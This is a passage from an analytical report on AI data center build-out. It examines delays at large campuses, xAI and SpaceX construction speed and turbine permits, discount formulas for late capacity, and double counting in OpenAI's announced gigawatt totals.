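Even on the new schedule, Meta would keep its promises to start Hyperion in 2028, though only just, and to have 2 gigawatts there by 2030. The 5-gigawatt ambition is harder to judge because Zuckerberg gave no date for it. TBPN Digest's *Meta announces Prometheus* (2025) gives a period of three to four years, which would mean July 2029 at the latest.

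The dates Epoch AI first gave for these campuses have since moved by about one month for Fairwater's first building, two for New Carlisle, four for Abilene, eight to fourteen for Prometheus and twelve for Hyperion. The nearest dates had little time to slip, but every date except the one for Fairwater's first building moved by at least a third of the time that remained in November 2025, including the date for the whole Fairwater campus. If a campus now due at the end of 2029 slipped by a third of its remaining time, it would open about a year late. Five campuses are too few to establish a general rate, and the later dates may move again.

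### What share of projects run late?

The research firm Sightline Climate (2026) tracks 777 data centers of more than 50 megawatts announced since 2024, totaling 190 gigawatts. In February 2026 it counted about 140 projects worldwide, totaling at least 16 gigawatts, that were due to open that year. It estimated that 30 to 50 percent of this capacity was unlikely to come online by the end of the year.

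That range is Sightline Climate's judgement, based on what happened in 2025. *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) reports that 26 percent of the capacity expected that year slipped and another 10 percent of projects put back their opening dates. Latitude Media (2026) instead reports that 26 percent of the 110 projects due that year slipped. Both figures can be right only if the late projects were of average size.

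Sightline Climate's figures could support a higher estimate of delays. Only about 5 of the 16 gigawatts were under construction in February, and construction typically takes 12 to 18 months. If only those 5 gigawatts opened in 2026, 69 percent of the capacity would be late. To keep the late share to 50 percent, developers would have to open 3 more gigawatts that they had not visibly started, in about ten months, and to keep it to 30 percent, about 6 more. The estimate therefore holds only if construction is unusually fast or more projects were under way than Sightline Climate had counted.

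There probably were more, since Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, found that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction on their own sites. They also argue that much of the missing capacity was never realistic for 2026. One developer announced a 5-gigawatt "Data City" with 300 megawatts to open that year, but satellite images show no work at the site. The three write for SemiAnalysis, which sells its own data center forecasts. In the six months to June, its forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1 percent for capacity the big cloud companies build for themselves in North America, and by less than 5 percent for capacity other developers build and lease out.

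Both firms could be right, because SemiAnalysis excludes speculative projects before forecasting, while Sightline Climate counts what developers announce. A raw list of announcements needs a much larger discount than a list limited to projects with land, permits and power. But a forecast that hasn't changed may still be wrong.

Wang told Latitude Media that delays seem to be worst among smaller and newer developers. This favours the campuses in the table, which large companies are building or paying for. But Latitude Media reports that Amazon, Meta and the Stargate companies don't share their timelines, and a project with no public date can't be counted as late in a survey. QTS, which does publish its projects' status, had announced nearly 5 gigawatts since January 2024. About a quarter of that was still under construction despite commitments to open by the end of 2025.

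SynMax, a satellite data company, estimated a similar share using a different definition. It expected 40 percent of US AI data center projects due in 2026 to miss their deadlines by more than three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* report. SynMax looked for milestones such as cleared land and foundations in satellite images, then checked them against permits, public statements and interviews. Tom's Hardware doesn't give the number of sites, so it isn't clear how precise the 40 percent is.

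A project due in January 2026 that opens that November is late under SynMax's definition, but Sightline Climate would count it as delivered in 2026. If a project is due in December and opens a month later, it is late for Sightline Climate but not for SynMax. The two percentages measure different things, so they can't be averaged, and neither gives the typical delay in months.

SynMax's clearest case is Oracle's 1.4-gigawatt Stargate campus in Shackelford County. It was due in the second half of 2026, but in early April only one of six cleared plots showed signs of construction. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of 2026 but considered 2027 more realistic. Epoch AI's June data also put the first capacity there in January 2027. OpenAI and Oracle denied any delay.

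Later reports add little to these figures. In July 2026, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) covered an outlook from a firm called Currence. The outlook repeats Sightline Climate's February figures of 777 projects, 190 gigawatts and 30 to 50 percent, and does not count what had opened since.

In a partial count based on Epoch AI's site estimates, Abilene, Prometheus, New Carlisle and Fairwater together added about 2 gigawatts of IT power in the first eleven months of 2026. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that nearly 6 gigawatts of large data centers opened worldwide in 2025, a record. So total capacity can still grow quickly when large campuses are late.

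Some late projects may never open. In *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026), Wang says that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project is dead. Sightline Climate had recorded only nine cancellations by February, but it may still list some abandoned projects as late.

### Why many sites slip at once

Many campuses depend on the same few suppliers. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that connecting a site to the grid can take seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. In April 2026, the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record demand. Most of these projects will probably never be built, but the real ones have to compete for the same connections. Oracle's Larry Ellison had talked of up to 20 buildings at Abilene, but the grid could supply only eight, according to The Information.

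Companies that can't wait for the grid often turn to gas turbines, which are also scarce. Tom's Hardware reports that jet engines, which can also drive generators, had delivery dates between 2028 and 2030 for orders placed in 2025. A manufacturer that falls six months behind can delay every campus waiting for its turbines.

Transformers, which change the voltage of the power supply, have the same problem. Most need special bushings (insulated connections), and Knuhtsen and colleagues say suppliers were quoting delivery times of three to five years for them. Several large electrical equipment manufacturers had sold out their main production lines three to four years ahead. New factories take time too. Hitachi Energy announced one in Virginia in September 2025 and expects to open it in 2028.

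Construction executives say they are short of electricians and pipe fitters, who can work at only one site at a time. A shortage of memory for AI chips, one of the limits in AI 2027's forecast, could also delay many campuses at once, because a building with power but no chips adds no operational capacity.

These shortages favour companies with money, including those building the largest campuses, because developers can pay in advance to keep their place in the queue. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the usual advance payment for on-site power equipment at 10 to 15 percent. If a buyer cancels, the manufacturer can give that place to the next buyer, so a cancellation may speed up another site even though total supply stays the same.

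Shortages may also affect how many campuses open near the end of the decade. Wood Mackenzie estimates that developers added 25 gigawatts to their plans in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the previous quarter (Munis, 2026).

Other causes are specific to one site. Sightline Climate (2026) reports that winter weather in January damaged the liquid cooling at Abilene and took the data centers offline for a few days.

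The Stargate campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, has been delayed much longer. Oracle planned to power it with two on-site gas plants, each just below the pollution limit that would require a stricter permit. State regulators found the plants too close to that limit. In April 2026 Oracle withdrew its turbine applications and proposed fuel cells, but those also needed a new gas pipeline. The state land office had already refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review. In June, Oracle still expected to deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis expects first power in 2029. Epoch AI's 6 November list shows the whole site finished in 2028, so either SemiAnalysis or Epoch AI is probably wrong by at least a year.

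OpenAI can train at Abilene or Shackelford if only the New Mexico campus is late, but a general shortage of turbines or transformers would delay those sites too.

### From months late to a discount

If capacity doubles every T months and every site opens d months late, then capacity on any given date is what the original schedule had d months earlier. The fraction that remains is

2^(−d/T)

The next table gives this factor, the discount for delay, for three doubling times. The first two come from Epoch AI's trends in the largest site's computing capacity and IT power. The third comes from the slower growth in power that Epoch AI's projections imply until May 2028.

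| Delay at every site | Doubling in 7 months | Doubling in 10 months | Doubling in 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 67% | 76% | 86% |
| 6 months | 55% | 66% | 79% |
| 12 months | 30% | 44% | 63% |
| 18 months | 17% | 29% | 50% |

A delay reduces computing capacity by a larger share when planned growth is faster. If capacity is planned to double every 7 months, it more than triples in a year, so a 12-month delay leaves 30 percent of the capacity planned for a given date. If growth has slowed to a doubling every 18 months by 2030, the same delay leaves 63 percent.

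The 10-month column applies if only the buildings and power are a year late and companies fill them with the newest chips when they open. In that case, 44 percent of the computing capacity remains. If the chips are also a year behind, the 7-month column applies and 30 percent remains.

The formula applies to a schedule that doesn't yet allow for delays, such as a list of dates companies have announced. A doubling time measured from opened sites already includes their delays. If a forecast extends that trend to 2030, discounting it for a normal delay would count the delay twice, so only delays longer than those of 2024 to 2026 should lower the forecast.

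The formula also treats every site as late, including larger ones that nobody has announced yet. It therefore greatly overstates the effect on 2030 capacity when a single campus finishes in 2029 instead of 2028. That campus loses a year of use but still has its full capacity in 2030.

If every opening still to come were 12 months later, the five campuses would have 88 percent of their scheduled IT power at the end of 2029, compared with the 44 percent that the formula gives for a 10-month doubling time. On Epoch AI's latest schedules, they will have about 8.1 gigawatts between them by then. The delay would reduce that to about 7.2 gigawatts, because Hyperion's 947-megawatt second phase would not be finished. Fairwater (the largest site), New Carlisle and Prometheus would all still be finished, and Hyperion's first phase would be finished only just in time.

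The two results differ because the trend requires new and bigger campuses to keep opening through 2029, while the total capacity of a list of known sites stops growing once they are complete. A forecaster who adds up named campuses should therefore apply the delay to each phase separately and see which phases miss the date. The formula suits a forecast based on continued growth, in which a shared delay also pushes back the largest future sites.

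All the hardware for a full-size training run has to be ready when the run starts, so a 120-day run that finishes by the end of 2030 needs its hardware by early September. Hyperion, due at the end of 2029, could be eight months late and still host that run at full size. An 8.6-month run would have to start by mid-April, so Hyperion could be only about three and a half months late.

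## Does the speed of Colossus justify a smaller discount?

Colossus 1, xAI's first campus in Memphis, is the best evidence that a company can build much faster than these delays suggest. On 2 September 2024, Musk posted that his team had brought 100,000 H100s online over the weekend. "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days," he wrote (reproduced in Fortune, 2024). He also promised to double the cluster to 200,000 chips "in a few months". Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* reports that all 200,000 were running by 17 February 2025, five and a half months later. NVIDIA wrote that systems of this size can take many months to years to build, and that training on Colossus began 19 days after the first rack arrived.

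Musk gave the 122-day figure only after the work was finished, so it is good evidence of how fast xAI can build but not of whether the company meets dates it sets in advance. The doubling is evidence of that, since xAI roughly met the date it had promised.

### What made Colossus 1 fast

xAI didn't have to put up a building. It leased a closed Electrolux appliance factory, and Epoch AI dates the first visible work there to 24 April 2024, 131 days before Musk's post.

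xAI didn't wait for the grid either. According to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, a profile of the Memphis sites, the first 150-megawatt grid connection went live on 1 May 2025, eight months after the first 100,000 chips. xAI filled the gap with gas turbines, up to 18 in the summer of 2024 and about 35 by March 2025, with a total capacity of 421 megawatts.

Large Tesla batteries smoothed the load, which can jump by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second when hundreds of thousands of chips train in step. They also helped xAI get its grid connection in less than a year. The utility would supply the site only if xAI agreed to cut its demand by 50 to 80 percent whenever the grid was under stress. xAI could accept this condition because it had batteries and turbines on site.

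xAI was also the developer, the owner of the chips and their only user, so Musk could settle most questions himself. At Abilene, those three roles belong to Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI.

Finally, Colossus 1 was small compared with the campuses announced in 2025. Its first 100,000 chips needed 139 megawatts of IT power and the full 200,000 needed 278 megawatts, less than the one building Microsoft now runs at Fairwater in Wisconsin.

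Some of the equipment that let xAI build the site quickly was temporary, and replacing it later reduced capacity for a while. In the autumn of 2025 xAI swapped air-cooled chillers for permanent cooling towers. Epoch AI estimates that the campus's capacity fell from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e during the work and recovered by November.

### What would still work at several gigawatts?

The old factory matters less than it first seemed. In March 2026 xAI started a new building at Colossus 2, nicknamed MiniHard. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos expected it to reach 450 to 500 megawatts in about five months (*SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, 2026). Epoch AI gives February 2027 for what is probably the same building. The two dates may be compatible, because Epoch AI normally allows 150 days between a finished roof and running chips. On either date, xAI would have built a half-gigawatt data center from scratch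 in under a year.

Batteries should scale well too, since they come finished from a factory. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reports that xAI is installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours of them at Colossus 2. That would run a one-gigawatt campus for about six hours, so they can cover an interruption but can't replace a power plant.

Turbines are a harder problem. Colossus 2 ran on 27 turbines in February 2026 and 69 in July, when their capacity exceeded 1.2 gigawatts. The permanent plant that will replace them needs 41 larger turbines for about the same output. At that rate, 15 gigawatts would take around 500 of these larger turbines, and manufacturers are sold out years ahead. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed in April to buy about $2 billion of mobile turbines and also casts some turbine blades itself.

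Even so, power seems to be falling behind. In August 2026 Musk told investors that SpaceX aimed to have far more power and cooling than chips, according to the transcript published by Stock Alarm (2026). By November, Knuhtsen and colleagues had identified more than 9 gigawatts of upcoming SpaceX data centers but only a little over 8 gigawatts of power for them. They add that SpaceX often finds the power for a site after construction starts.

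Having one person in charge helps at any size, but a crew can work at only one site at a time. By April 2026 xAI had stopped work on a plant to recycle cooling water and moved the plant's workers to other sites. In October, SpaceX was offering employees 20 percent extra pay for six-week assignments at two of its computing sites, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026).

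### The dispute over the turbines

xAI also saved time by running turbines without the usual air permits. In March 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center photographed about 35 at Colossus 1 from the air, most of them without a permit. xAI began removing the temporary ones around May, as grid power arrived, and later got a permit for 15.

For Colossus 2, xAI put its turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 the state's regulators decided that turbines on trailers were "mobile sources" and needed no permit if each stayed on its trailer and left within twelve months. The first chips at Colossus 2 were running by October. The permit for the permanent plant came in March 2026, so waiting for it would have delayed those chips by nearly five months, and waiting for the plant itself would have taken longer.

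The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI under the Clean Air Act, arguing that a turbine that runs continuously in one place isn't mobile. The US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case on national security grounds, but *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports that a judge refused in October 2026. On 30 October, Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's request for dismissal. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), she held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan, but she has not yet ruled on whether xAI broke the law.

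SpaceX has to phase out the temporary turbines whatever the court decides, because it agreed with the state to retire all 69 by July 2027 (Bavto, 2026). If the permanent plant is late, Colossus 2 could temporarily lose capacity, as Colossus 1 did when xAI replaced its cooling. Other developers who copy the method also can't assume that their state will exempt them or that a court will uphold the exemption.

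### Colossus 2 was fast but late

At Colossus 2, xAI did announce dates in advance. The company bought a warehouse in early 2025, and Epoch AI saw land clearing begin on 28 February. By August, SemiAnalysis had counted enough chillers to cool about 200 megawatts, and noted that xAI had done in six months what took 15 months at Abilene. Epoch AI estimates that 239 megawatts of IT power was running by 19 October.

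The company's own build times are even shorter. The table compares the figures from Musk and Measured AI with the intervals in Epoch AI's timelines.

| Cluster | Days, company's count | Days, Epoch AI's timeline | Start of Epoch AI's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first 100,000 chips | 122 | 131 | First visible work on the site |
| Colossus 1, second 100,000 | About 92 | 168 | First 100,000 running |
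| Colossus 2, first 110,000 | 91 | 233 | Land clearing |
| Colossus 2, second 110,000 | 64 | 169 | First 110,000 running |

Epoch AI's dates may run a few weeks late, but that can't explain most of the difference. The company probably starts counting when it begins to install a cluster, which leaves out the months spent preparing the site or waiting for equipment. A forecaster who took 64 days as the gap between clusters would have expected the second cluster at Colossus 2 in late December 2025, more than three months before Epoch AI counts it as running.

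In May 2025 Musk said that Colossus 2 would reach about 1 gigawatt between November 2025 and February 2026. In mid-January 2026 he said it was the first gigawatt-scale training cluster and would grow to 1.5 gigawatts by April, according to Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world*. Epoch AI disagreed within days. Its images showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling, too little to run the planned 550,000 chips at full power even in winter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI now estimates that 239 megawatts of IT power was running in January, about a quarter of what Musk claimed.

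SpaceX's own filing also contradicts Musk. Before its shares went on sale, the company reported a "nameplate compute draw" of 1 gigawatt in March 2026, as quoted in *Musk: SpaceX Is Actively Seeking More AI Compute Customers* (2026). This figure is the number of installed chips multiplied by the power each needs, so it includes chips that aren't drawing power. It also covers the whole company, including roughly 300 megawatts at Colossus 1. Colossus 2 therefore had at most about 700 megawatts of chips installed two months after Musk's announcement.

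Epoch AI estimates that the campus then grew quickly, from 490 megawatts of IT power in early April to 946 in mid-June. At a PUE of 1.4, the June figure is about 1.3 gigawatts of facility power, so the site passed 1 gigawatt between those dates, one to four months after the end of the period Musk had given. If he meant IT power, Colossus 2 in mid-June still had slightly less than he had promised.

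The second promise slipped further. SpaceX reported 0.3 gigawatts of new chips between July and September. If they all went to Colossus 2, the campus passed 1.5 gigawatts of facility power by the end of September, about five months late. In August, Epoch AI projected that the campus would reach 1.5 gigawatts of IT power in February 2027, ten months late.

Epoch AI was also too optimistic. In November 2025, it expected Colossus 2 to pass 1 gigawatt of facility power in February 2026.

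By this measure, xAI was about as late as Oracle was at Abilene, although xAI built much faster. Companies that build quickly also tend to promise earlier dates. The discount depends on how late a company usually is, so Colossus 2 doesn't justify a smaller one.

### The fastest builder and the rest

Epoch AI gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years for a large campus to reach 1 gigawatt of facility power, measured from the first visible land clearing or construction until 1 gigawatt is online, even if more buildings are to come. The one-year figure is probably Epoch AI's old projection for Colossus 2, from February 2025 to February 2026. Colossus 2 actually took between 13 and 16 months, which is still near the fast end of the range.

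Colossus 2 also grew faster than Abilene once its first chips were running. According to Epoch AI, it went from 278,000 to 1.1 million H100e in eight months, while Abilene took 13 months to go from 130,000 to about a million.

Colossus gets attention because it was built so fast, and the fastest build in a group is a poor guide to the average. A forecaster who assumed that every campus takes 15 months would expect one that broke ground in January 2028 to open in April 2029. At 3.6 years, it would open in August 2031, too late for a 2030 forecast. Even the average build time in Epoch AI's sample may be too short, because Epoch AI gives build times only for sites that have reached 1 gigawatt or that it expects to do so, which leaves out campuses that stall earlier.

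One reason to give the fastest builder extra weight is that the largest training run needs only one very large site, so a single company that builds unusually fast could make it possible even if everyone else is late. But the company or a tenant has to use the site for training. SpaceX rents much of its capacity to others, and Musk told investors in August that he expected perhaps 10 percent of the company's compute to go to training its own model, Grok. At that share, if SpaceX reached 10 gigawatts, about 1 gigawatt would go to training Grok, the size Musk had promised for Colossus 2 alone.

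### Capacity that nobody has announced yet

The speed of Colossus is more useful for forecasting how much capacity companies can still add by the end of 2030. Every discount so far applies only to announced projects. If a campus takes two years to build, a company can break ground as late as September 2028 and have it ready by September 2030, in time for a 120-day run. It may not announce the site until 2028. At Colossus 2's pace of 15 months, construction could start in mid-2029. Only the slowest campuses, which take 3.6 years, would need to start by early 2027.

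A simple model shows how large the missing part could be. Suppose total capacity doubles every T months and a campus takes B months to build. Then the share of capacity M months from now that comes from sites on which nobody has started work is

1 − 2^(−(M − B)/T)

There are 45 months between December 2026 and September 2030. The table uses the two doubling times for IT power given earlier, 10 months (the recent trend in the largest site) and 18 months (the slower growth that Epoch AI projects).

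| Build time | Doubling in 10 months | Doubling in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 90% | 72% |
| 24 months | 77% | 55% |
| 43 months | 13% | 7% |

With a two-year build time, more than half of the capacity in September 2030 would come from sites that don't exist yet. That share is an upper limit on the capacity missing from a list of announcements, because companies often announce a campus before they start building it, and later phases of a campus can open years after the first. The estimate also depends on continued growth, which shortages of turbines or money could prevent.

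A forecaster who adds up named campuses should also add capacity for campuses not yet announced, very little for 2027 and a great deal for 2030. Forecasts that extrapolate a trend don't need this correction, because past growth already includes sites that nobody had heard of two years earlier.

Microsoft had slowed its leasing at the end of 2024, but Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found that it signed contracts for more than 10 gigawatts in the first seven months of 2026, mostly for capacity due in late 2027 and 2028. Almost none of this capacity could have been on a list of announcements made in 2025, although some of it may be in buildings that other developers had already announced.

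In 2025, SpaceX's plans consisted of Colossus 1 and about 1 gigawatt at Colossus 2. By November 2026, Knuhtsen and colleagues counted 3.6 gigawatts under construction, some of it at sites that weren't in any plan a year earlier. One of these sites is at Starbase, the company's rocket campus in Texas. Another is a former gun range next to Colossus 2, which they expect SpaceX to build on in about four months.

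Suppliers can also learn of new capacity before a company announces it. SemiAnalysis told its clients on 23 June 2026 that someone was seeking equipment for another 5 to 10 gigawatts in 2027. Musk announced SpaceX's plans six weeks later.

### SpaceX's 20-gigawatt target

On that August call, Musk said that SpaceX's "tentative target" was to have 20 gigawatts of power and cooling online by the end of 2027, but that he didn't expect to reach it. If about a quarter of the projects ran late, he said, the company would probably have close to 15 gigawatts "at the power plant level". His discount was therefore 25 percent, the same as EPRI's medium scenario applies to projects in advanced planning. Like EPRI's, his figure is a guess, and it assumes that the other three quarters of the projects open on time.

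The 15 gigawatts is also power plant capacity, which has to run cooling as well as chips. At a PUE of 1.4, the plants could supply at most about 10.7 gigawatts of IT power, and less if SpaceX keeps some turbines in reserve. That fits Musk's statement that SpaceX would be closer to 10 gigawatts of chips than to 5. A forecaster who entered the 20 gigawatts as computing capacity would therefore count about twice what Musk expected.

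In October he raised the target. The table gives SpaceX's nameplate compute, which leaves out cooling. The figures come from *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) and Stock Alarm's transcript.

| Date | Nameplate compute (GW) | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 0.6 | Company accounts |
| March 2026 | 1.0 | Company accounts |
| June 2026 | 1.4 | Company accounts |
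| September 2026 | 1.7 | Company accounts |
| December 2026 | 2.5 to 3 | Musk, October 2026 |
| December 2027 | 13 | Musk, October 2026 |

Musk said he would be surprised if SpaceX had less than 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027. To get there from 1.7 gigawatts, it would have to add about 0.75 gigawatts a month for 15 months, compared with 0.1 a month in the third quarter of 2026. It would also need roughly 16 to 18 gigawatts of power plants to run 13 gigawatts of chips, which is more than Musk had thought realistic in August.

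A shortage of money or chips could also stop it. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that SpaceX would have to spend at least $225 billion on computing in 2027, nearly three times the whole company's current rate of capital spending. Its chip purchases would equal 29 to 58 percent of Nvidia's current annual revenue, compared with 16 percent for Nvidia's largest direct customer today.

Outside forecasts vary widely. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues believe SpaceX is on track for about 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027. Morgan Stanley expects about 8 gigawatts in 2028 and 16 by 2030, according to NextBigFuture's *Morgan Stanley Agrees SpaceX Can Deploy 8 Gigawatts of AI Data Center*. Its 2028 figure is well below Musk's target for 2027, but about six times the capacity SpaceX had announced by the end of 2025. Discounting those announcements for delay would have made a forecast for SpaceX worse.

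Little of this would be in one place. Bavto points out that Memphis and Southaven can't hold 15 gigawatts, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect SpaceX to look for land across the country. Colossus 2 would probably still be the largest single site. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect its expansions to add nearly 2 gigawatts in just under a year, which would take it well past the 1.5 gigawatts in Epoch AI's August projection and past the 2.3 gigawatts Epoch AI projects for the largest campus in May 2028.

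## How many of the announced gigawatts are counted twice?

SpaceX mostly builds and owns its campuses, so a forecaster can total its capacity from the company's own statements. OpenAI rents most of its capacity, and the companies that build, equip and power a site for OpenAI often announce it as their own project. This leads to double counting, where a forecaster adds the same physical capacity more than once.

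### One site in five announcements

The same data center can appear in a programme total, a developer's campus announcement, a cloud contract, a chip supply deal and a load request (an application to a utility for a large amount of power). The table shows how the Stargate site in Saline Township, Michigan, appears in all five, using Epoch AI's April 2026 survey of Stargate sites.

| Announcement | How the site appears | How certain |
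|---|---|---|
| Programme total | One of seven US Stargate sites, with 1.4 GW of planned facility power | Confirmed |
| Developer's campus | "The Barn", by the developer Related Digital | Confirmed |
| Cloud contract | Oracle will own the hardware and OpenAI will use it, so the site is probably part of their 4.5 GW agreement | Probable |
| Chip supply deal | Probably Nvidia chips, so possibly part of Nvidia's 10 GW | Unconfirmed |
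| Load request | The utility DTE Energy will supply all the power | Supplier confirmed |

A forecaster who adds up Stargate's 10 gigawatts, Oracle's 4.5 and Nvidia's 10 could count the same campus three times. Adding a list of developers' projects or a utility's load forecast would count it again.

At the Stargate site in Milam County, Texas, SoftBank will own the chips and OpenAI will use them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026), so Oracle's contract presumably doesn't cover the site. Nobody outside the companies knows which chips it will hold. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy is building the campus and plans to supply most of its power from its own new plants, so a utility's list may show only a small part of the load. A list of cloud contracts or load requests would therefore miss some Stargate sites while counting others twice.

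### OpenAI's 36 gigawatts

OpenAI's 2025 deals with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom add up to 26 gigawatts. Adding Stargate's 10 gives 36, and adding Oracle's 4.5 gives 40.5. The last step clearly counts Oracle's 4.5 gigawatts twice, because OpenAI presented the Oracle agreement as part of Stargate from the start.

It is less clear whether Stargate's 10 gigawatts overlap with the chip deals. OpenAI wrote that the Nvidia partnership "complements" its work with Microsoft, Oracle, SoftBank and the Stargate partners, which could mean additional buildings or chips for the buildings already planned. Two days after that announcement, Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's projects as needing 10 to 17 gigawatts. The 17 is probably Nvidia's 10 plus the nearly 7 that OpenAI then planned at Stargate sites, which assumes no overlap.

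The three chip deals shouldn't overlap with each other, since each is for a different company's chips. Two deals could count the same power if one company's chips later replaced another's, but few chips installed from late 2026 onwards are likely to need replacing by 2030. So the overlap that matters is between the 26 gigawatts in the chip deals and Stargate's 10 gigawatts.

Abilene, the first Stargate site, probably doesn't overlap with the chip deals, because it uses Blackwell chips and the first gigawatt under the Nvidia deal was to use Rubin. That leaves at most 8.8 of Stargate's 10 gigawatts that could be counted twice. Subtracting all 8.8 would reduce the announced 36 gigawatts to about 27.

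OpenAI also had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, of which up to 0.3 was at Abilene. None of this capacity can be part of chip deals that start in the second half of 2026. Including it, OpenAI's total under the 2025 announcements is about 29 to 38 gigawatts.

Double counting therefore accounts for at most a quarter of the 36 gigawatts. A larger share had no site. In April 2026, the seven Stargate sites that Epoch AI tracked had just over 9 gigawatts of planned facility power, including 1.2 at Abilene. Even if chips from the three deals filled every site except Abilene, about 18 of the 26 gigawatts would still have had no site. If the deals count IT power rather than facility power, the shortfall is closer to 20.

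### Which chips go to which sites?

Epoch AI could confirm the chips only at Abilene, where the developer, Crusoe, had disclosed 50,000 Blackwell GPUs per building. It thought the other six sites would probably use Nvidia chips too, first Blackwell and later Rubin.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had agreed to lease about 8 gigawatts of IT power at PORTS-Pike, a campus that SB Energy is building at a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio (OpenAI, 2026). Only Nvidia hardware will go there. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028 and construction to continue through 2032. The campus is not among Epoch AI's seven sites, and OpenAI doesn't mention Stargate in the announcement.

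Nvidia is guaranteeing part of the lease and power payments for the first 4.25 gigawatts of the PORTS-Pike campus in Ohio, and it has an option on the remaining 3.75 gigawatts. *NVIDIA backs Ohio AI campus for OpenAI at PORTS-Pike* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the guarantee takes effect in phases as data centers open between 2028 and 2030.

A forecaster can use these figures to set bounds on OpenAI's announced capacity for the end of 2030. The table gives IT power before any discount for delay or cancellation. For sites with only a facility power figure, IT power is that figure divided by a PUE of 1.4.

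| Capacity | Lower bound (GW) | Upper bound (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Older capacity outside Stargate | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Seven Stargate sites | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| PORTS-Pike | 4.25 | 8 |
| TensorWave's AMD capacity | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Other AMD and Broadcom chips | 0 | 15.5 |
| Total | 12.4 | 32.4 |

The lower bound for the older capacity assumes that OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts was facility power. The lower bound in the last row assumes that the remaining AMD and Broadcom chips either go into sites already listed or never arrive. The upper bound assumes that they all go into new buildings. It also assumes that PORTS-Pike is finished by 2030, two years before OpenAI expects construction to end, so that bound is very unlikely.

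By comparison, adding the 10 gigawatts often quoted for PORTS-Pike to the earlier 36 would give 46.

Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* provides a rough check on the table. It puts OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia compute through 2030, or about 16 if Nvidia takes up its option in Ohio. The table's first three rows, which would be mostly or entirely Nvidia chips, add up to 12.0 and 16.4 gigawatts.

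The close match is partly luck, because Nvidia doesn't list the sites or define its gigawatt. Still, it suggests that most of Nvidia's 12 gigawatts are in buildings that OpenAI and its landlords have already announced, and that few of those buildings are meant for AMD or Broadcom chips.

### Does TensorWave count toward AMD's 6 gigawatts?

On 16 November 2026, TensorWave, a cloud company that uses only AMD chips, announced a six-year agreement to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts. The 457 megawatts is IT capacity spread over several US data centers, according to the Chinese financial news site 每经网 (*TensorWave与OpenAI签署六年协议，将提供457兆瓦AMD AI算力基础设施*, 2026). TensorWave expects to deliver the first part in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028.

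Neither company has said outright whether the capacity is part of AMD's 6 gigawatts. An OpenAI executive said the agreement would "advance our previously announced partnership with AMD", and Dina (2026), in *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity*, treats the deal as part of that partnership. Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026) attributes the "about 8%" in its title to TensorWave's president. That would put the capacity inside the 6 gigawatts, of which 457 megawatts is 7.6 percent, but the article concludes that the companies have left the question open.

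OpenAI probably counts every AMD chip installed for its use toward its purchases from AMD, because it earns its AMD shares in stages as those purchases grow.

If the 457 megawatts are part of the 6 gigawatts, the 36-gigawatt sum stays the same. If they are extra, the sum rises to about 36.5 gigawatts, and the upper bound in the table rises from 32.4 to 32.9 because another 457 megawatts of AMD chips would still need a data center.

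The lower bound includes TensorWave in either case. Oracle or SoftBank will own the hardware at all seven Stargate sites, and PORTS-Pike is only for Nvidia, so TensorWave's sites are almost certainly separate. They are also far from complete, and Nexithon Technologies puts the company's installed capacity at 35 megawatts.

TensorWave says it has secured more than 2 gigawatts of long-term data center capacity. That total may include the OpenAI sites, and if TensorWave leases them from other companies, those companies may announce them too.

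OpenAI must also be planning to put AMD chips somewhere other than TensorWave. In July, an OpenAI executive said the company would deploy AMD's new servers "at massive scale" starting towards the end of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026), but TensorWave's first capacity comes too late for that. If the earlier servers go into a Stargate site, some of AMD's 6 gigawatts overlap with Stargate.

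### Owners, users and mixed units

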